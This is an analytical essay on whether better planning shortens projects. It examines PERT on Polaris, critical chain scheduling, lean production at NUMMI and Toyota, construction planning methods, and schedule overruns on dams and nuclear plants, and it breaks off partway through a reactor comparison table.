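Kelley and Walker pointed out that PERT predicts completion dates that are too early. Suppose two tasks run side by side, each equally likely to take 4 or 6 months, and the next task needs both. PERT uses the average of 5 months for each, so the next task is forecast to start after 5 months. But both tasks finish in 4 months only a quarter of the time, so the average wait is 5.5 months. With ten such tasks, the average wait is almost exactly 6 months. The error is worst where many chains of work meet, as they do in a missile programme.

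The Navy publicised PERT heavily. All Hands' *SP Plus PERT Gave Polaris Its Spurt* (1960) credited the Special Projects Office and PERT with the missile's rapid development. A Navy film of the 1960s promoted PERT as the way to develop the submarines and missiles two years ahead of schedule, according to Periscope Film's *PERT Program & U.S. Navy Polaris Ballistic Missile Submarine Development*. GAO's *Fleet Ballistic Missile Program Offers Lessons for Successful Programs* (1990) reports that Polaris did go from concept development to deployment quickly, in three and a half years, three years ahead of the original schedule.

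However, the Navy had changed much more than its scheduling. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Selling a Strategy* recounts that the Defense Department gave Polaris emergency priority for funds in January 1958, a month before work on PERT began. The Special Projects Office also had first claim on staff, and the missile that entered service in 1960 was an interim version with a shorter range. More resources and a lower specification could explain much of the three years, just as priority for labour helps to explain how quickly the *Robert E. Peary* was built.

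Sapolsky (1972), in *The Polaris System Development*, went further and questioned whether managers had used PERT at all. According to his central finding, quoted by Laufer and Russell (2014), none of the contractors' executives he interviewed about the original system had used its data, and many assumed the Navy's technical officers had. The technical officers thought the programme evaluators used it. The evaluators pointed to the Navy's representatives at the factories, who said it must have been someone else.

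In Sapolsky's view, PERT did not contribute directly to the missile's technical success, and the admiral in charge wanted "the facade, not the substance". PERT's charts and computers impressed visitors and helped to keep auditors and budget officials away. PERT may therefore have saved time by reducing official interference, but that would be a gain from lighter oversight rather than from better planning.

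The interviews don't prove that PERT was useless. Contractors had to list their tasks and dependencies to fill in the network, and that may have exposed some problems even if nobody read the printouts. Kelley and Walker noted that the Navy used PERT mainly to evaluate schedules that contractors had already made by other means, and argued that it would be more valuable if contractors used it to make the schedules. General Electric later did this, building its plans from the bottom up, according to a recollection in PMI's *Some Reflections on PERT and Project Management*.

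GAO attributed the long-run success of the Navy's submarine missiles to stable funding, responsibility for the system throughout its life, experienced staff who stayed, technical expertise and good management. The five management practices it listed included open communication and Navy representatives at contractors' plants, but no scheduling technique. GAO cautioned that its comparison of six weapons programmes could not establish cause and effect. Still, the programme managers stayed for an average of six years, against 27 months elsewhere in defence, and this could easily have mattered more than computerised scheduling.

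### Hidden slack and critical chain scheduling

Contractors had a reason to keep their real plans out of PERT. The same PMI recollection describes firms managing an internal schedule, a contract schedule and the PERT network. A firm might want to finish a task a month or two early without showing the government the earlier date. The official plan then contained slack that only the contractor knew about, much like the padding that Kelley and Walker suspected at Repauno.

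Critical chain scheduling, which the management writer Eliyahu Goldratt popularised in the 1990s, tries to recover this kind of slack. The planner finds the longest chain of tasks, taking account of shared crews as well as the order of work, and gives each task a time estimate it has roughly an even chance of meeting, with no safety margin. The planner then adds a shared margin, called a buffer, at the end of the project, and smaller buffers where side chains join the main chain.

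Suppose nine tasks follow one another. Each has an even chance of finishing within 2 weeks, but its manager asks for 3 to be safe, so the ordinary plan takes 27 weeks. If delays are independent, early finishes partly offset late ones, and the uncertainty in the total grows with the square root of the number of tasks. A shared margin of √9 × 1, or 3 weeks, then gives the whole project similar protection. Adding it to the 18 weeks for the nine tasks gives a plan of 21 weeks.

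The six-week saving is a reduction in the forecast and may not shorten the work itself. If each crew in the ordinary plan started as soon as the previous one finished, the project would already take about 18 weeks on average. The method saves real time only where crews wait for their planned start dates or let the work expand to fill the time allowed. That does happen, but the extent varies from firm to firm, so a saving at one company is weak evidence of what another would save.

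The buffer also depends on delays being independent. If one late design holds up all nine tasks by a week each, the project takes 27 weeks and the 3-week buffer covers only a third of the overrun. Construction delays often have shared causes, such as a design change or bad weather. Managers who learn that the planner will cut their estimates also have a reason to inflate them, much as officials inflated priority ratings in 1942.

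Most of the evidence for critical chain scheduling is success stories from firms that chose to adopt it, which are weak evidence for the same reasons as the publicity for Polaris. ENR, a construction trade magazine, mentioned a proposal to combine the idea with critical-path scheduling, but only as something the industry might try. The Louisville shutdowns are better evidence because the plant measured the hours before and after on jobs it repeated many times a year.

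## Lean production, from Toyota's factories to building sites

Lean production, which Toyota had largely worked out by the 1960s, is meant to remove the waiting between tasks, whereas critical-path schedules set dates for them. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990), the book that made lean production famous, presented the results of a five-year MIT study of the car industry. It reported that lean factories used half the labour, half the space and half the investment in tools of ordinary mass production. Few claims about the benefits of better organisation have stronger data behind them, although the data mostly describe running factories rather than building them.

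### Little's law

The time that work spends waiting depends on how much of it is under way. Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, gives the relationship for any system that is neither filling up nor emptying:

average time in the system = work in progress / throughput

Suppose a workshop finishes 10 electrical panels a week and has 120 in progress. The average panel takes 12 weeks but needs only 2 weeks of work. With 40 panels in progress, the average falls to 4 weeks, even though nobody works faster. The workshop can get down to 40 by starting 5 panels a week instead of 10 for 16 weeks, while still finishing 10 a week. With fewer than 20 in progress, it would finish fewer than 10 a week, because each panel needs 2 weeks of work.

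Having fewer panels on the workshop floor shortens the customer's wait only if orders don't wait somewhere else instead. If the workshop finishes 10 panels a week and has 300 on order, a new order takes 30 weeks, however few of the 300 are on the floor. Manufacturers of large power transformers are in this position. Leaner production would shorten their queues only if it also raised their output.

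### How a factory runs with less inventory

The simplest way to reduce work in progress is to move parts in smaller batches. Suppose 100 brackets each need one minute on each of three machines. If workers finish the whole batch on one machine before moving it to the next, the job takes 300 minutes. If they pass each bracket along as soon as it is ready, the job takes 102.

Small batches are practical only if machines can switch quickly between parts. Changing the die on a stamping press, which shapes steel sheets into body panels, used to take several hours. If a change takes 4 hours and the factory can lose at most a tenth of the press's time to changes, it has to run each part for at least 36 hours. With a 10-minute change, it can switch after 90 minutes. *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing* (MacDuffie and Krafcik, 1992) reports that most Japanese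 plants had cut the change to under ten minutes, often without major investment. The gain therefore came largely from better planning.

Under pull ordering, a workstation makes more parts only when the next one has used some, which limits the stock between them. A level schedule mixes models evenly through the day. A plant that built all its estate cars on Fridays would need its suppliers to hold a week's stock of estate-car parts or keep enough capacity for the Friday peak.

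Toyota's workers could also stop the assembly line when they found a defect. In the bracket example, suppose the first machine drifts out of alignment and the operator of the second notices as soon as a bad bracket arrives. By then the first machine has made 100 bad brackets if they move in large batches, but only one or two if they move one at a time.

MacDuffie and Krafcik argue that low inventories help mainly indirectly, by making managers deal with the problems that made spare stock necessary. But low inventories also make a factory fragile. One late delivery can shut it down, so the system needs reliable suppliers and workers who can fix problems themselves.

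### Framingham, Takaoka and NUMMI

In 1986 MIT researchers visited a General Motors plant at Framingham, Massachusetts, and Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan. Framingham had weeks' worth of parts piled beside some workstations and a large area of finished cars awaiting repair. When surveyed about how many days of inventory Takaoka held, a Toyota manager asked whether the translator had meant minutes.

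The third plant was NUMMI, a joint venture between GM and Toyota in Fremont, California. GM had closed its factory there in 1982, and Toyota's managers reopened it in 1984 to build small cars for GM to sell.

| | GM Framingham | Toyota Takaoka | NUMMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly hours per car | 31 | 16 | 19 |
| Defects per 100 cars | 135 | 45 | 45 |
| Assembly space per car (square feet, for a year's output) | 8.1 | 4.8 | 7.0 |
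| Parts in stock | 2 weeks | 2 hours | 2 days |

The hours are adjusted for differences in car size, optional equipment and how much welding each plant did itself. Before adjustment, Framingham needed 40.7 hours and Takaoka 18.0.

NUMMI is the most informative of the three because it kept so much of the old factory. About 80% of its workers had worked for GM at Fremont, and they belonged to the same union. The old building had a poor layout. NUMMI held more stock than Takaoka because many of its parts came 5,000 miles from Japan. Fremont's quality had consistently been the worst in GM, according to the Lean Enterprise Institute, so the workers and the site can hardly explain NUMMI's results.

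Toyota changed almost everything else. It supplied the senior managers and the car's design, and the venture built a new stamping plant beside the welding area. The union agreed to replace a long list of job categories with two. NUMMI spent an average of 35 hours on each potential recruit, according to *Faster, Better, Cheaper in the History of Manufacturing*, whereas Fremont had sometimes hired temporary workers from the bar across the street. People who had lost their jobs when the old plant closed may also have been unusually willing to accept new methods. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of many changes, including some new equipment and a car that may have been easier to assemble.

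The choice of Framingham also exaggerates the gap. When Womack and colleagues extended the survey to about 90 plants, Framingham was the worst American-owned plant in it. Framingham had needed nearly twice as much labour per car as the Japanese plant it was compared with, but by 1989 the average plant of the three big American carmakers needed only 48% more than the average plant in Japan. Plants within Japan also differed by a factor of two.

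Takaoka also had many more robots than Framingham. MacDuffie and Krafcik tried to separate the effects of automation from those of organisation by dividing plants that made non-luxury cars into four groups. They classed each plant as lean or not based on its inventories, its repair space and how it trained, paid and organised its workers.

| Type of plant | Hours per car | Defects per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
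| Mass production, less automated | 41 | 104 |
| Lean production, less automated | 35 | 73 |
| Mass production, more automated | 30 | 79 |
| Lean production, more automated | 22 | 49 |

Output per hour is about 1.9 times as high in the last row as in the first. Lean plants produced 1.2 times as much per hour as other plants among the less automated ones, and 1.4 times as much among the more automated ones, which is between a quarter and a half of the total difference on a log scale. These figures are rough, since very few plants were lean but not automated, and a company that runs its factories well may also design cars that are easier to build. They suggest that lean organisation raised output per hour by perhaps 20–40%, well short of doubling it.

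### How long GM took to catch up

NUMMI was running at full speed by the autumn of 1986, about two years after it opened, but GM needed much longer to get similar results from its own factories. Toyota's productivity had passed that of American carmakers as early as the 1960s, according to Cusumano in *Manufacturing Innovation*. GM managers from Framingham toured NUMMI in the 1980s, and one of them concluded that the plant must have been hiding its repair areas and inventories.

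By 2003 GM had caught up at its best plants. The Harbour Report, an annual survey of car factories, found that GM's small-car factory at Lordstown, Ohio, needed 21.38 hours per vehicle that year and NUMMI needed 22.65 (The Vindicator, *TOP PLANTS*). WardsAuto's *Efficiency Jumps* reported that GM owned four of the five most labour-efficient plants in North America. The two small-car factories made different models, so the comparison is loose, but GM seems to have taken nearly 20 years to match a factory it half owned.

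Part of the delay arose because the practices depend on one another. A plant that cuts its inventories before its workers can solve problems will stop often, and MacDuffie and Krafcik saw a strong temptation in any crisis to bring back the spare stock and the separate inspectors. Womack and colleagues thought a company would make only limited progress unless its survival was in danger. Neither explanation involves secrecy or a shortage of money. A planner who knew the whole system could perhaps build a new organisation around it from the start, as Toyota did in GM's old building at Fremont, but would find an existing organisation much harder to change.

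### Two tests of management training

Unlike comparisons between factories, the randomised trial in Indian textile plants can rule out that the better factories had other advantages. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India* describes the trial, which covered 17 large firms near Mumbai with 28 plants between them. Consultants spent a month assessing every plant, then four months in the plants of 11 firms, introducing 38 basic practices such as analysing defects daily and keeping the floor clear.

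Before the consulting, most plants held months of excess yarn, as shown in a chart from the study reproduced by Verhoogen (2017), and checking and mending faulty cloth took up 19% of the labour. The consulting cut defects by about half. Output, the relevant measure for anyone waiting for more cloth, rose by only 9.4%. Productivity rose more, by 17%, presumably because the plants also needed fewer inputs.

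Firms that got the consulting also opened more new plants over the next three years than the others. This shows that well-run firms add capacity by expanding more often, but not that they build any one plant sooner.

When Bloom and colleagues returned nine years after the experiment, they found that many of the practices had spread between plants of the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. The most common reasons firms gave for dropping practices were that managers had left and directors had too little time.

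The American government ran a much larger programme, Training Within Industry, during the Second World War. It offered supervisors at war contractors three ten-hour courses, on instructing new workers, handling people and improving work methods. Each class had no more than ten people. American instructors later took the courses to Japan, where the one on work methods became the main inspiration for Toyota's practice of continuous improvement.

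*The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2021) traces all 11,575 firms that applied for training. Only about half received any, because there were too few instructors. Most instructors were volunteers who taught one course in one small district before returning to their jobs, so a firm's chance of training depended largely on whether an instructor was available nearby. Trained and untrained firms had similar sizes, locations and growth before the programme, which makes the comparison close to an experiment.

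| Difference from applicants without training | First year | Tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 5.3% | 16% |
| Total factor productivity | 6% | 27% |

The course on handling people had the largest effect, and the course on work methods reduced inventories. In a comment with the same title, Lima, Moeller and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis with other samples and statistical methods and got similar results.

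A gain of 27% is surprisingly large for ten hours of a supervisor's time. The main estimates cover only firms that stayed in business throughout, and 90% of trained firms survived for ten years, compared with 64% of the others. Bianchi and Giorcelli tested whether this difference in survival could have distorted the results and found little sign that it had. They think the training started a process of steady improvement, which fits the gradual rise in productivity.

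For a buildout, the early figure matters more, because a gain that takes ten years to develop comes after the plant has opened. Training Within Industry also did little to speed up American mobilisation. Only 8% of the firms it eventually trained had taken a course by the end of 1942, when munitions output had already been growing rapidly for a year.

### Keeping crews moving on a building site

The bracket example also applies to construction. Suppose four trades each need a week per floor in a ten-storey building. If each trade finishes the whole building before the next one starts, the work takes 40 weeks. If each follows one floor behind the last, it takes 13 weeks with the same crews and the same hours of work. Builders already overlap trades where they can, so better planning can't achieve most of this saving. But delays often disrupt the sequence. If the electricians lose a week on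 one floor, every trade behind them loses it too, unless there is an empty floor between them.

In the 1990s the engineers Glenn Ballard and Greg Howell developed the Last Planner System to make this kind of handover more reliable. The "last planner" is the foreman who decides what a crew will do next. The trades first work backwards from a milestone to agree who hands over what to whom. They then look several weeks ahead for anything that might stop a task, such as a missing drawing or delivery. Each week, foremen promise only the tasks that are ready to start. At the end of the week the team counts how many promises it kept and records why it missed the rest. Lean Construction Institute's *The Last Planner System* calls the result percent plan complete:

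percent plan complete = 100 × tasks finished as promised / tasks promised

On ordinary sites, only about 54% of the work planned for a week gets done, according to *Last Planner System* (Vincent, 2026), a software vendor's blog post. The figure is only a rough indication, but a rate like that would slow a project. If a crew needs three others to finish first, and each has an independent 54% chance of doing so, the crew can start on time in only 16% of weeks. If each chance rises to 80%, it can start on time in 51% of weeks. Bhaidani, Rybkowski and colleagues (2016), in *Percent Planned Complete*, add that reliable sites can work in smaller batches and hold less material, much as Toyota did.

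Percent plan complete is a poor proxy for project duration. A foreman can raise it by promising less work, and it counts a trivial task the same as one on the critical path. *Assessing the Impacts of an IT LPS Support System on Schedule Accomplishment* linked higher scores to two parts of the system, standardised planning and the systematic removal of obstacles. That finding is useful to a site manager, but it doesn't show how many weeks a project saved.

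*The Last Planner System*, by Buildots, which sells software for tracking construction progress, comes closer to measuring time. The company found that the amount of work a trade completed typically varied by 56% from one week to the next, and by 46% on projects that used the Last Planner System. Projects with steadier output were less likely to finish late. Buildots estimated that halving the variation from 50% to 25% would cut the risk of late delivery by a factor of six. That estimate assumes uneven work causes delay, but other causes of delay, such as design changes, also make crews stop and start. Contractors who choose the system may also be better organised to begin with.

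Much of the other evidence consists of case reports. *Last Planner System* (Arroyo and Valladares, 2016) describes a Chilean builder of social housing that tried the method on one project, after earlier ones had varied widely in duration and profit. With so much variation, a single project could turn out well or badly for many reasons other than the method. Construction has no trial comparable to the Indian one, in which a lottery decided which sites received the method.

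### Time on the tools

Another way to look for a planning gain is to measure the share of a shift that workers spend on the work itself. Observers walk around a site at random times and note whether each person is working, waiting, walking, fetching materials or getting instructions. If the true share is 40%, an estimate from 400 independent observations will usually be within about 5 percentage points of it. Real surveys need more than 400 because crews wait together, so the observations aren't independent. People also tend to look busy when they see the observer.

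In such surveys of large industrial sites, direct work commonly takes up between a third and a half of the shift. Workers need some of the remaining time for breaks, instructions and setting up safely. But if better preparation raised direct work from 40% to 50% of the shift, the same crew would do 25% more work in a day, and a task limited by labour would take 20% less time.

Advanced Work Packaging is the best-known attempt to get that increase. The Construction Industry Institute, a research body whose members include large owners and contractors, promotes it for refineries, power plants and similar projects. Builders decide at the start in what sequence to build the parts of the plant. Engineers then issue drawings, and buyers order materials, in the same sequence. Before a crew starts a section, a planner assembles a package covering a week or two of the crew's work and releases it only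 when the drawings, materials, scaffolding and permits are all ready.

The Institute has advertised productivity gains of up to 25% and savings of about 10% in total installed cost. These figures come from case studies and the experience of companies that adopted the method, not from controlled comparisons, and the 25% reflects the best results. A gain that large is plausible where crews spend most of their day waiting, but it is probably too high as an average for well-run sites. Preparing the packages also takes extra planners, whose cost offsets some of the savings.

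### From hours saved to an earlier opening

Saving labour lets a new plant open earlier only if labour was setting the finish date. Suppose better preparation cuts by 20% the time needed for each stage of the small plant from the first section (foundations, building, installation and testing), with crews of the same size.

| Equipment order | Finish before (month) | Finish after (month) |
|---|---|---|
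| Placed after the permit | 22 | 21 |
| Placed on the first day | 20 | 17 |
| Placed on the first day, with a 24-month transformer | 29 | 28 |

Lean construction and early ordering save more time together than separately. Lean construction saves one month on the original schedule, but three if the equipment arrives early. Early ordering alone saves two months, so together they save five. With a two-year wait for a transformer, most of that gain disappears.

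The owner or contractor also has to choose speed. A contractor whose crews become 25% more productive can finish sooner or hire fewer people, and hiring fewer people is often more attractive on a fixed-price contract. Detroit's carmakers made a similar choice. The gap between the most and least productive of the six big carmakers in North America fell from 10.5 hours of labour per vehicle in 2003 to 3.5 in 2007, according to a press release in Autoblog's *Chrysler ties Toyota for most efficient manufacturer in North America* (2008). The three American companies narrowed the gap partly by paying tens of thousands of workers to leave, and their production fell.

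Where skilled workers are scarce, the hours saved can raise throughput instead, because the contractor can send people to the next project sooner.

Lean production most clearly saves calendar time when a factory changes its product. Womack and colleagues found that Toyota's Takaoka plant could switch to a new generation of car in a few days, while mass-production plants still closed for months. Some of the difference came from buying flexible machines, so planning doesn't account for all of it. The saving also applies only to existing factories.

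## Late megaprojects: dams and nuclear plants

Lean methods work best on repetitive jobs. A large dam or nuclear plant involves little repetition, takes most of a decade to build and usually opens late. If poor planning caused all of the delay, better planning could cut the total duration by a little over a quarter. That estimate holds both for dams compared with their own schedules and for American reactors of the 1980s compared with the better-run ones. The actual gain from planning would be smaller, because the delays also reflect optimistic forecasts, bad ground and inexperienced builders.

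### How late large projects run

Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2014), in *Should we build more large dams?*, compared forecasts with outcomes for 245 dams in 65 countries, dating from 1934 to 2007. The average dam took 8.6 years from approval by the main financiers and decision makers to full operation, not including the studies and negotiations before approval. Eight in ten were late. The average overrun was 2.3 years, or 44% of the forecast, and the median was 27%. Forecasts did not become more accurate over the period.

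Removing the average delay would cut 2.3 years from 8.6, or about 27%. This is less than the 44% overrun because an overrun is measured against the forecast, which is shorter than the actual duration. If a project overruns by a fraction *s*, the delay makes up *s*/(1 + *s*) of its actual duration. A dam with the median overrun of 27% would therefore have finished 21% sooner if it had kept to its schedule.

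*Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2019) compares dams with other kinds of project. It was written for a Canadian inquiry into a hydroelectric scheme. The last column of the table applies the formula to the report's averages.

| Type of project | Projects | Mean schedule overrun | Late share of actual duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 191 | 65% | 39% |
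| Rail | 308 | 48% | 32% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 274 | 42% | 30% |
| Coal, oil and gas power | 124 | 36% | 26% |
| Wind power | 53 | 22% | 18% |
| Roads | 963 | 20% | 17% |
| Power transmission | 50 | 8% | 7% |
| Solar power | 39 | 0% | 0% |

These shares are too high for a typical project because a few very late projects raise each average. The 19 Canadian dams in the sample ran 13% late on average, against 43% for dams elsewhere. If forecasts were equally optimistic everywhere, matching the Canadian record would cut construction time for other countries' dams by about 21%.

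Solar farms probably keep to their schedules because workers install thousands of identical panels that arrive finished from a factory. Ansar and colleagues found that dams took longer to build when the wall was longer, but not when generating capacity was greater. They conjecture that this is because crews have to fit the wall to the local geology, while the turbines are made in a factory. If they are right, much of the difference between sectors comes from the technology, and a dam builder could not close the gap by planning as well as a solar developer.

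### When an overrun is only a bad forecast

Suppose two governments each build a dam in 8 years. The first had forecast 7 years and the second 5, so the first dam overran its schedule by 14% and the second by 60%. The second overrun is larger only because the forecast was less accurate.

Ansar and colleagues found that dams in democracies overran their schedules by more than dams in autocracies, after allowing for national income and dam size. But they found no significant difference in how long the dams took to build, so the democracies had apparently made more optimistic forecasts.

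Planners can therefore eliminate overruns without building anything faster. Reference class forecasting, the remedy that Flyvbjerg recommends, bases estimates on how similar projects turned out rather than on a project's details. To be 80% sure of meeting a dam's schedule, planners would have to add 66% to the usual estimate. Pakistan expected its Diamer-Bhasha dam to take ten years from 2011, but Ansar and colleagues calculated that it should have allowed nearly 17. The longer forecast is more realistic and might persuade a government to build something else, but it would not make the dam open any sooner.

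A tunnel at Niagara Falls shows how hard it can be to separate bad luck from bad planning. In 2004 the utility Ontario Power Generation approved the 10.2-kilometre tunnel, which opened 42 months late. The rock was worse than expected, and the boring machine advanced 6.06 metres a day instead of 14.55. If those rates are averages over calendar days, boring took about 1,680 days instead of 700, which accounts for 32 of the 42 months. Flyvbjerg and Budzier blame the utility for underestimating the risk, since it had allowed only 36 weeks for tunnelling delays and thought this made it 90% certain of finishing on time. But a more realistic forecast would not have made the machine cut faster. To save the time, the utility would have needed a better survey and then a different route or machine.

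Ansar and colleagues cite an estimate that an exhaustive geological investigation can cost a third as much as the dam itself and still leave a considerable chance of missing bad ground.

Bad forecasts do cause some delay. Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, points out that when a project exceeds its budget, the owner often needs time to find more money and may have to ask for approval again. A better forecast would avoid that wait. A heavily padded schedule is the opposite error, and it can hide wasted time from anyone who looks only at overruns.

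### Bias, changing plans and the choice of baseline

Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about why the forecasts are so poor, though mostly about cost rather than time. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, studied 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. They concluded that strategic misrepresentation, or lying, best explained the low estimates, and that error could not explain them. In later work, Flyvbjerg also gives a large role to honest optimism.

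Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that 80% of dams were late and that the average overrun had stayed about the same for 60 years. If planners were making ordinary mistakes, overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out, and estimates would improve as planners learned.

A record of mostly late projects doesn't prove that planners lied, though they may have, because governments don't choose projects at random. The project with the most optimistic estimate tends to win, which Locatelli (2018) calls the winner's curse in *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* Suppose a government can afford one of three dams, each of which would really take 8 years. Honest planners are equally likely to forecast 6, 8 or 10 years for each. If the government picks the dam with the shortest forecast, that forecast will average 6.7 years, and the dam will open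 1.3 years late on average, a 20% overrun without any bias in the forecasts.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, call the choice between error and lying a false dichotomy. Locatelli describes a rival school that blames changes in scope, where the owner builds something different from what it first approved. A railway that gains two stations during design will cost more and take longer, even if the estimate was right for the original railway. Ahiaga-Dagbui and Smith, in *Rethinking construction cost overruns*, similarly argue that people confuse the causes of low estimates with the causes of overruns. Flyvbjerg and Budzier reply that planners know scope tends to grow and should allow for it. Their criticism of the forecast is fair, but it doesn't show that the time spent on the extra stations was wasted.

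Much of the disagreement is about which budget to measure from. Flyvbjerg compares the final cost with the budget at the time of the decision to build. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the budget at contract signing, which usually gives a smaller overrun. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) answer in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that the right baseline depends on the purpose. Measuring from the earlier budget shows whether politicians had good information when they approved the project, while measuring from the later one shows how well the contractor performed.

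Dutch transport projects cost 16.5% more than planned on average, but most came in under budget during construction, according to *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013). Eliasson (2023), in *Cost overruns in Swedish infrastructure projects*, found that estimates rose considerably during planning, while those made at the start of construction were about right on average. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, blames governments for committing to projects before anyone has assessed them properly.

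If schedules behave the same way, much of a project's delay arises before construction starts, as the plans change. Better site management would not remove that part, though finishing more of the design before approval might. But costs are an unreliable guide to schedules. About 10% of the dams that Flyvbjerg and Budzier studied had extreme cost overruns and 6% had extreme delays, but only 2% had both.

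The argument became bitter and made little further progress. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, argued that the evidence for systematic over-optimism came from flawed methods. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019), in *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era*, replied that their critics had left 13 of 14 alleged statistical errors unanswered. Settling the dispute would not show how much time the projects could have saved, because both sides were mainly trying to explain why the estimates were low.

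### Preparing before construction

Edward Merrow, who founded the consultancy Independent Project Analysis, has probably done the most to connect preparation with results. His 2011 book draws on 318 industrial megaprojects. Locatelli reports that Merrow calls front-end planning "the single most important predictive indicator of project success".

Merrow scores this preparation in three phases. The first covers the business case, the alternatives and how well the team works together. In the second and third, the owner investigates the site, develops the design and plans the construction in increasing detail. By the end, the owner should have good information about the soil and about the availability, cost and productivity of local labour. Thoroughly prepared projects usually kept to their budgets, while those with only a rough concept could miss them by 50% or more. Locatelli writes that schedules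 follow a similar pattern, but gives no figures for them.

This is a correlation, and companies that prepare well may also hire better contractors or choose easier projects. But poor preparation could plausibly cause delay, because crews who start with unfinished drawings sometimes build the wrong thing and have to remove it. Merrow's list of common mistakes includes cutting spending on preparation and putting pressure on the schedule, so rushing to start construction may delay the opening.

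Preparation also takes time. Suppose a plant needs 2 years of preparation and 8 of construction, and another 18 months of preparation would save 2 years of construction. The plant would then be finished in 9.5 years instead of 10, only six months sooner. The saving would be larger if engineers could do the same preparation faster, which is one attraction of AI scheduling for new reactors.

### The 26 months between two American reactors

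*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of where the time might go on a badly run project. It starts from two cost models that an engineering firm prepared for the US Department of Energy, both for a 1,144-megawatt reactor entering service in 1987. Construction takes 72 months in the model representing the cheapest group of American plants at the time, and 98 months in the one representing the median plant. If the median plant had gone as well as the cheapest ones, it would have opened 26 months earlier, cutting construction time by 27%.

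Forsyth and colleagues divide the 26 months among three immediate causes: rework, low productivity on the site and late supplies. They calculate the effect of the first two with a formula from Idaho National Laboratory:

new duration / old duration = 0.3 × *R*/*p* + 0.7

Here *R* is the amount of work including rework, relative to getting everything right the first time, and *p* is labour productivity relative to the well-run plant. Forsyth and colleagues set *R* at 1.327 and *p* at 0.75, so the median plant needs 1.327/0.75, or 1.77 times as many hours. The formula then gives a duration 1.23 times as long, or 88.6 months. This leaves 9.4 months unexplained, all of which they attribute to late supplies.

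They then ask who was responsible. The table gives the result in months, worked out from their percentages.

| Responsible party | Late supplies | Low productivity | Rework | Total | Share of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment suppliers | 9.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 10.4 | 40.1% |
| Design and management | 0 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 27.8% |
| Construction subcontractors | 0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 19.1% |
| Regulator | 0 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 13.0% |
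| All | 9.4 | 8.4 | 8.2 | 26.0 | 100% |
| Share of delay | 36.1% | 32.2% | 31.7% | 100% | |

Forsyth and colleagues call this a stylised exercise. Neither reactor is a real plant, and the decimal places come from arithmetic, not measurement. The productivity figure comes from Vogtle, a nuclear project in Georgia, where crews in 2020 and 2021 took 1.3 to 1.4 hours to do work that should have taken one. They set the rework figure so that the model's costs would match those of the median plant.

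The suppliers' large share is the least secure result, because it is mostly what remains after the other causes are subtracted. The 0.3 in the formula comes from a separate modelling study, which found that 5.4 times as much labour made a project 2.2 times as long. If the true number were 0.4 and nothing else changed, rework and low productivity would account for 22 months, leaving only 4 for late supplies. If it were 0.2, almost 15 would be left. The model would also count a delay as the supplier's if the designers had caused it by changing a drawing after the supplier started work.

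The regulator's share also depends on how Forsyth and colleagues assign responsibility for the rework caused by incomplete designs. They attribute all of it to the regulator because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission often ordered changes during construction in the 1970s and 1980s, but they acknowledge that the designers were probably responsible for some of it. Attributing all of it to the designers would reduce the regulator's share to about 2% and raise that of design and management to about 39%. The 26 months exclude time spent waiting for permission to start, which can also delay factories and gas terminals.

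The study's best direct evidence of poor planning is a survey of workers at 11 American nuclear sites, published in 1980. Workers reported losing about 24 hours a week, not counting rework.

| Reason for lost time | Hours per week |
|---|---|
| Materials not available | 6.8 |
| Overcrowded work areas | 4.6 |
| Tools not available | 4.3 |
| Getting in the way of other crews | 3.5 |
| Waiting for inspections | 2.6 |
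| Waiting for instructions | 2.3 |

The workers made these estimates themselves and may have exaggerated. Better planning could still reduce every item on the list, usually without more people or machines. But in the model, raising the median plant's productivity to that of the well-run one saves only 8.4 of the 98 months, or about 9%.

The model leaves out details needed to tell how much of the 26 months better planning could have saved. Ordering a pump earlier would count as planning, but finding a supplier that can make it correctly depends on industrial capacity, and redoing a bad weld is usually a problem of skill. If planning accounted for half of the gap, it would have shortened work on the median plant by 13 months, or 13%.

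### Contracts that get in the way of a new plan

Even when a manager can see a better sequence, the contractors may have no reason to follow it. Forsyth and colleagues describe a case at Heathrow's Terminal 5, where the steel-frame contractor had a fixed price and was losing money because the concrete contractor was late. The airport's owner agreed to pay the steel contractor's costs, plus a profit tied to meeting milestones. The steel contractor then rearranged its work around the delay, and the concrete contractor brought in more people. The recovery came partly from planning and partly from extra labour, but neither contractor had much incentive to help until the owner changed the terms.

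The disputes at Vogtle began before the builders had poured any nuclear-grade concrete. The contractors billed the owners $58 million for extra excavation, claiming that the owners had given them wrong information about the site. The owners paid half, and the contractors sued for the rest. Another dispute, over delays in regulatory approvals, involved $800 million.

Forsyth and colleagues suggest that countries such as Russia, China, Japan and South Korea do better partly because fewer separate companies are involved. The American evidence is mixed. The US Energy Information Administration found that reactors cost 35% less when the utility managed its own construction. An earlier analysis of a smaller sample found that the few plants utilities both designed and built themselves cost more than others. Utilities that manage their own construction probably have more experience to begin with,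 so the 35% figure likely overstates the benefit.

### Vogtle and the reactors of East Asia

Vogtle's owners originally expected to open two new reactors in 2016 and 2017, but the reactors opened in 2023 and 2024. The table compares their construction times with those of other reactors, measured from the first nuclear concrete to commercial operation.

| Reactor | Country | First concrete | Commercial operation | Years |
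|---|---|---|---|---|
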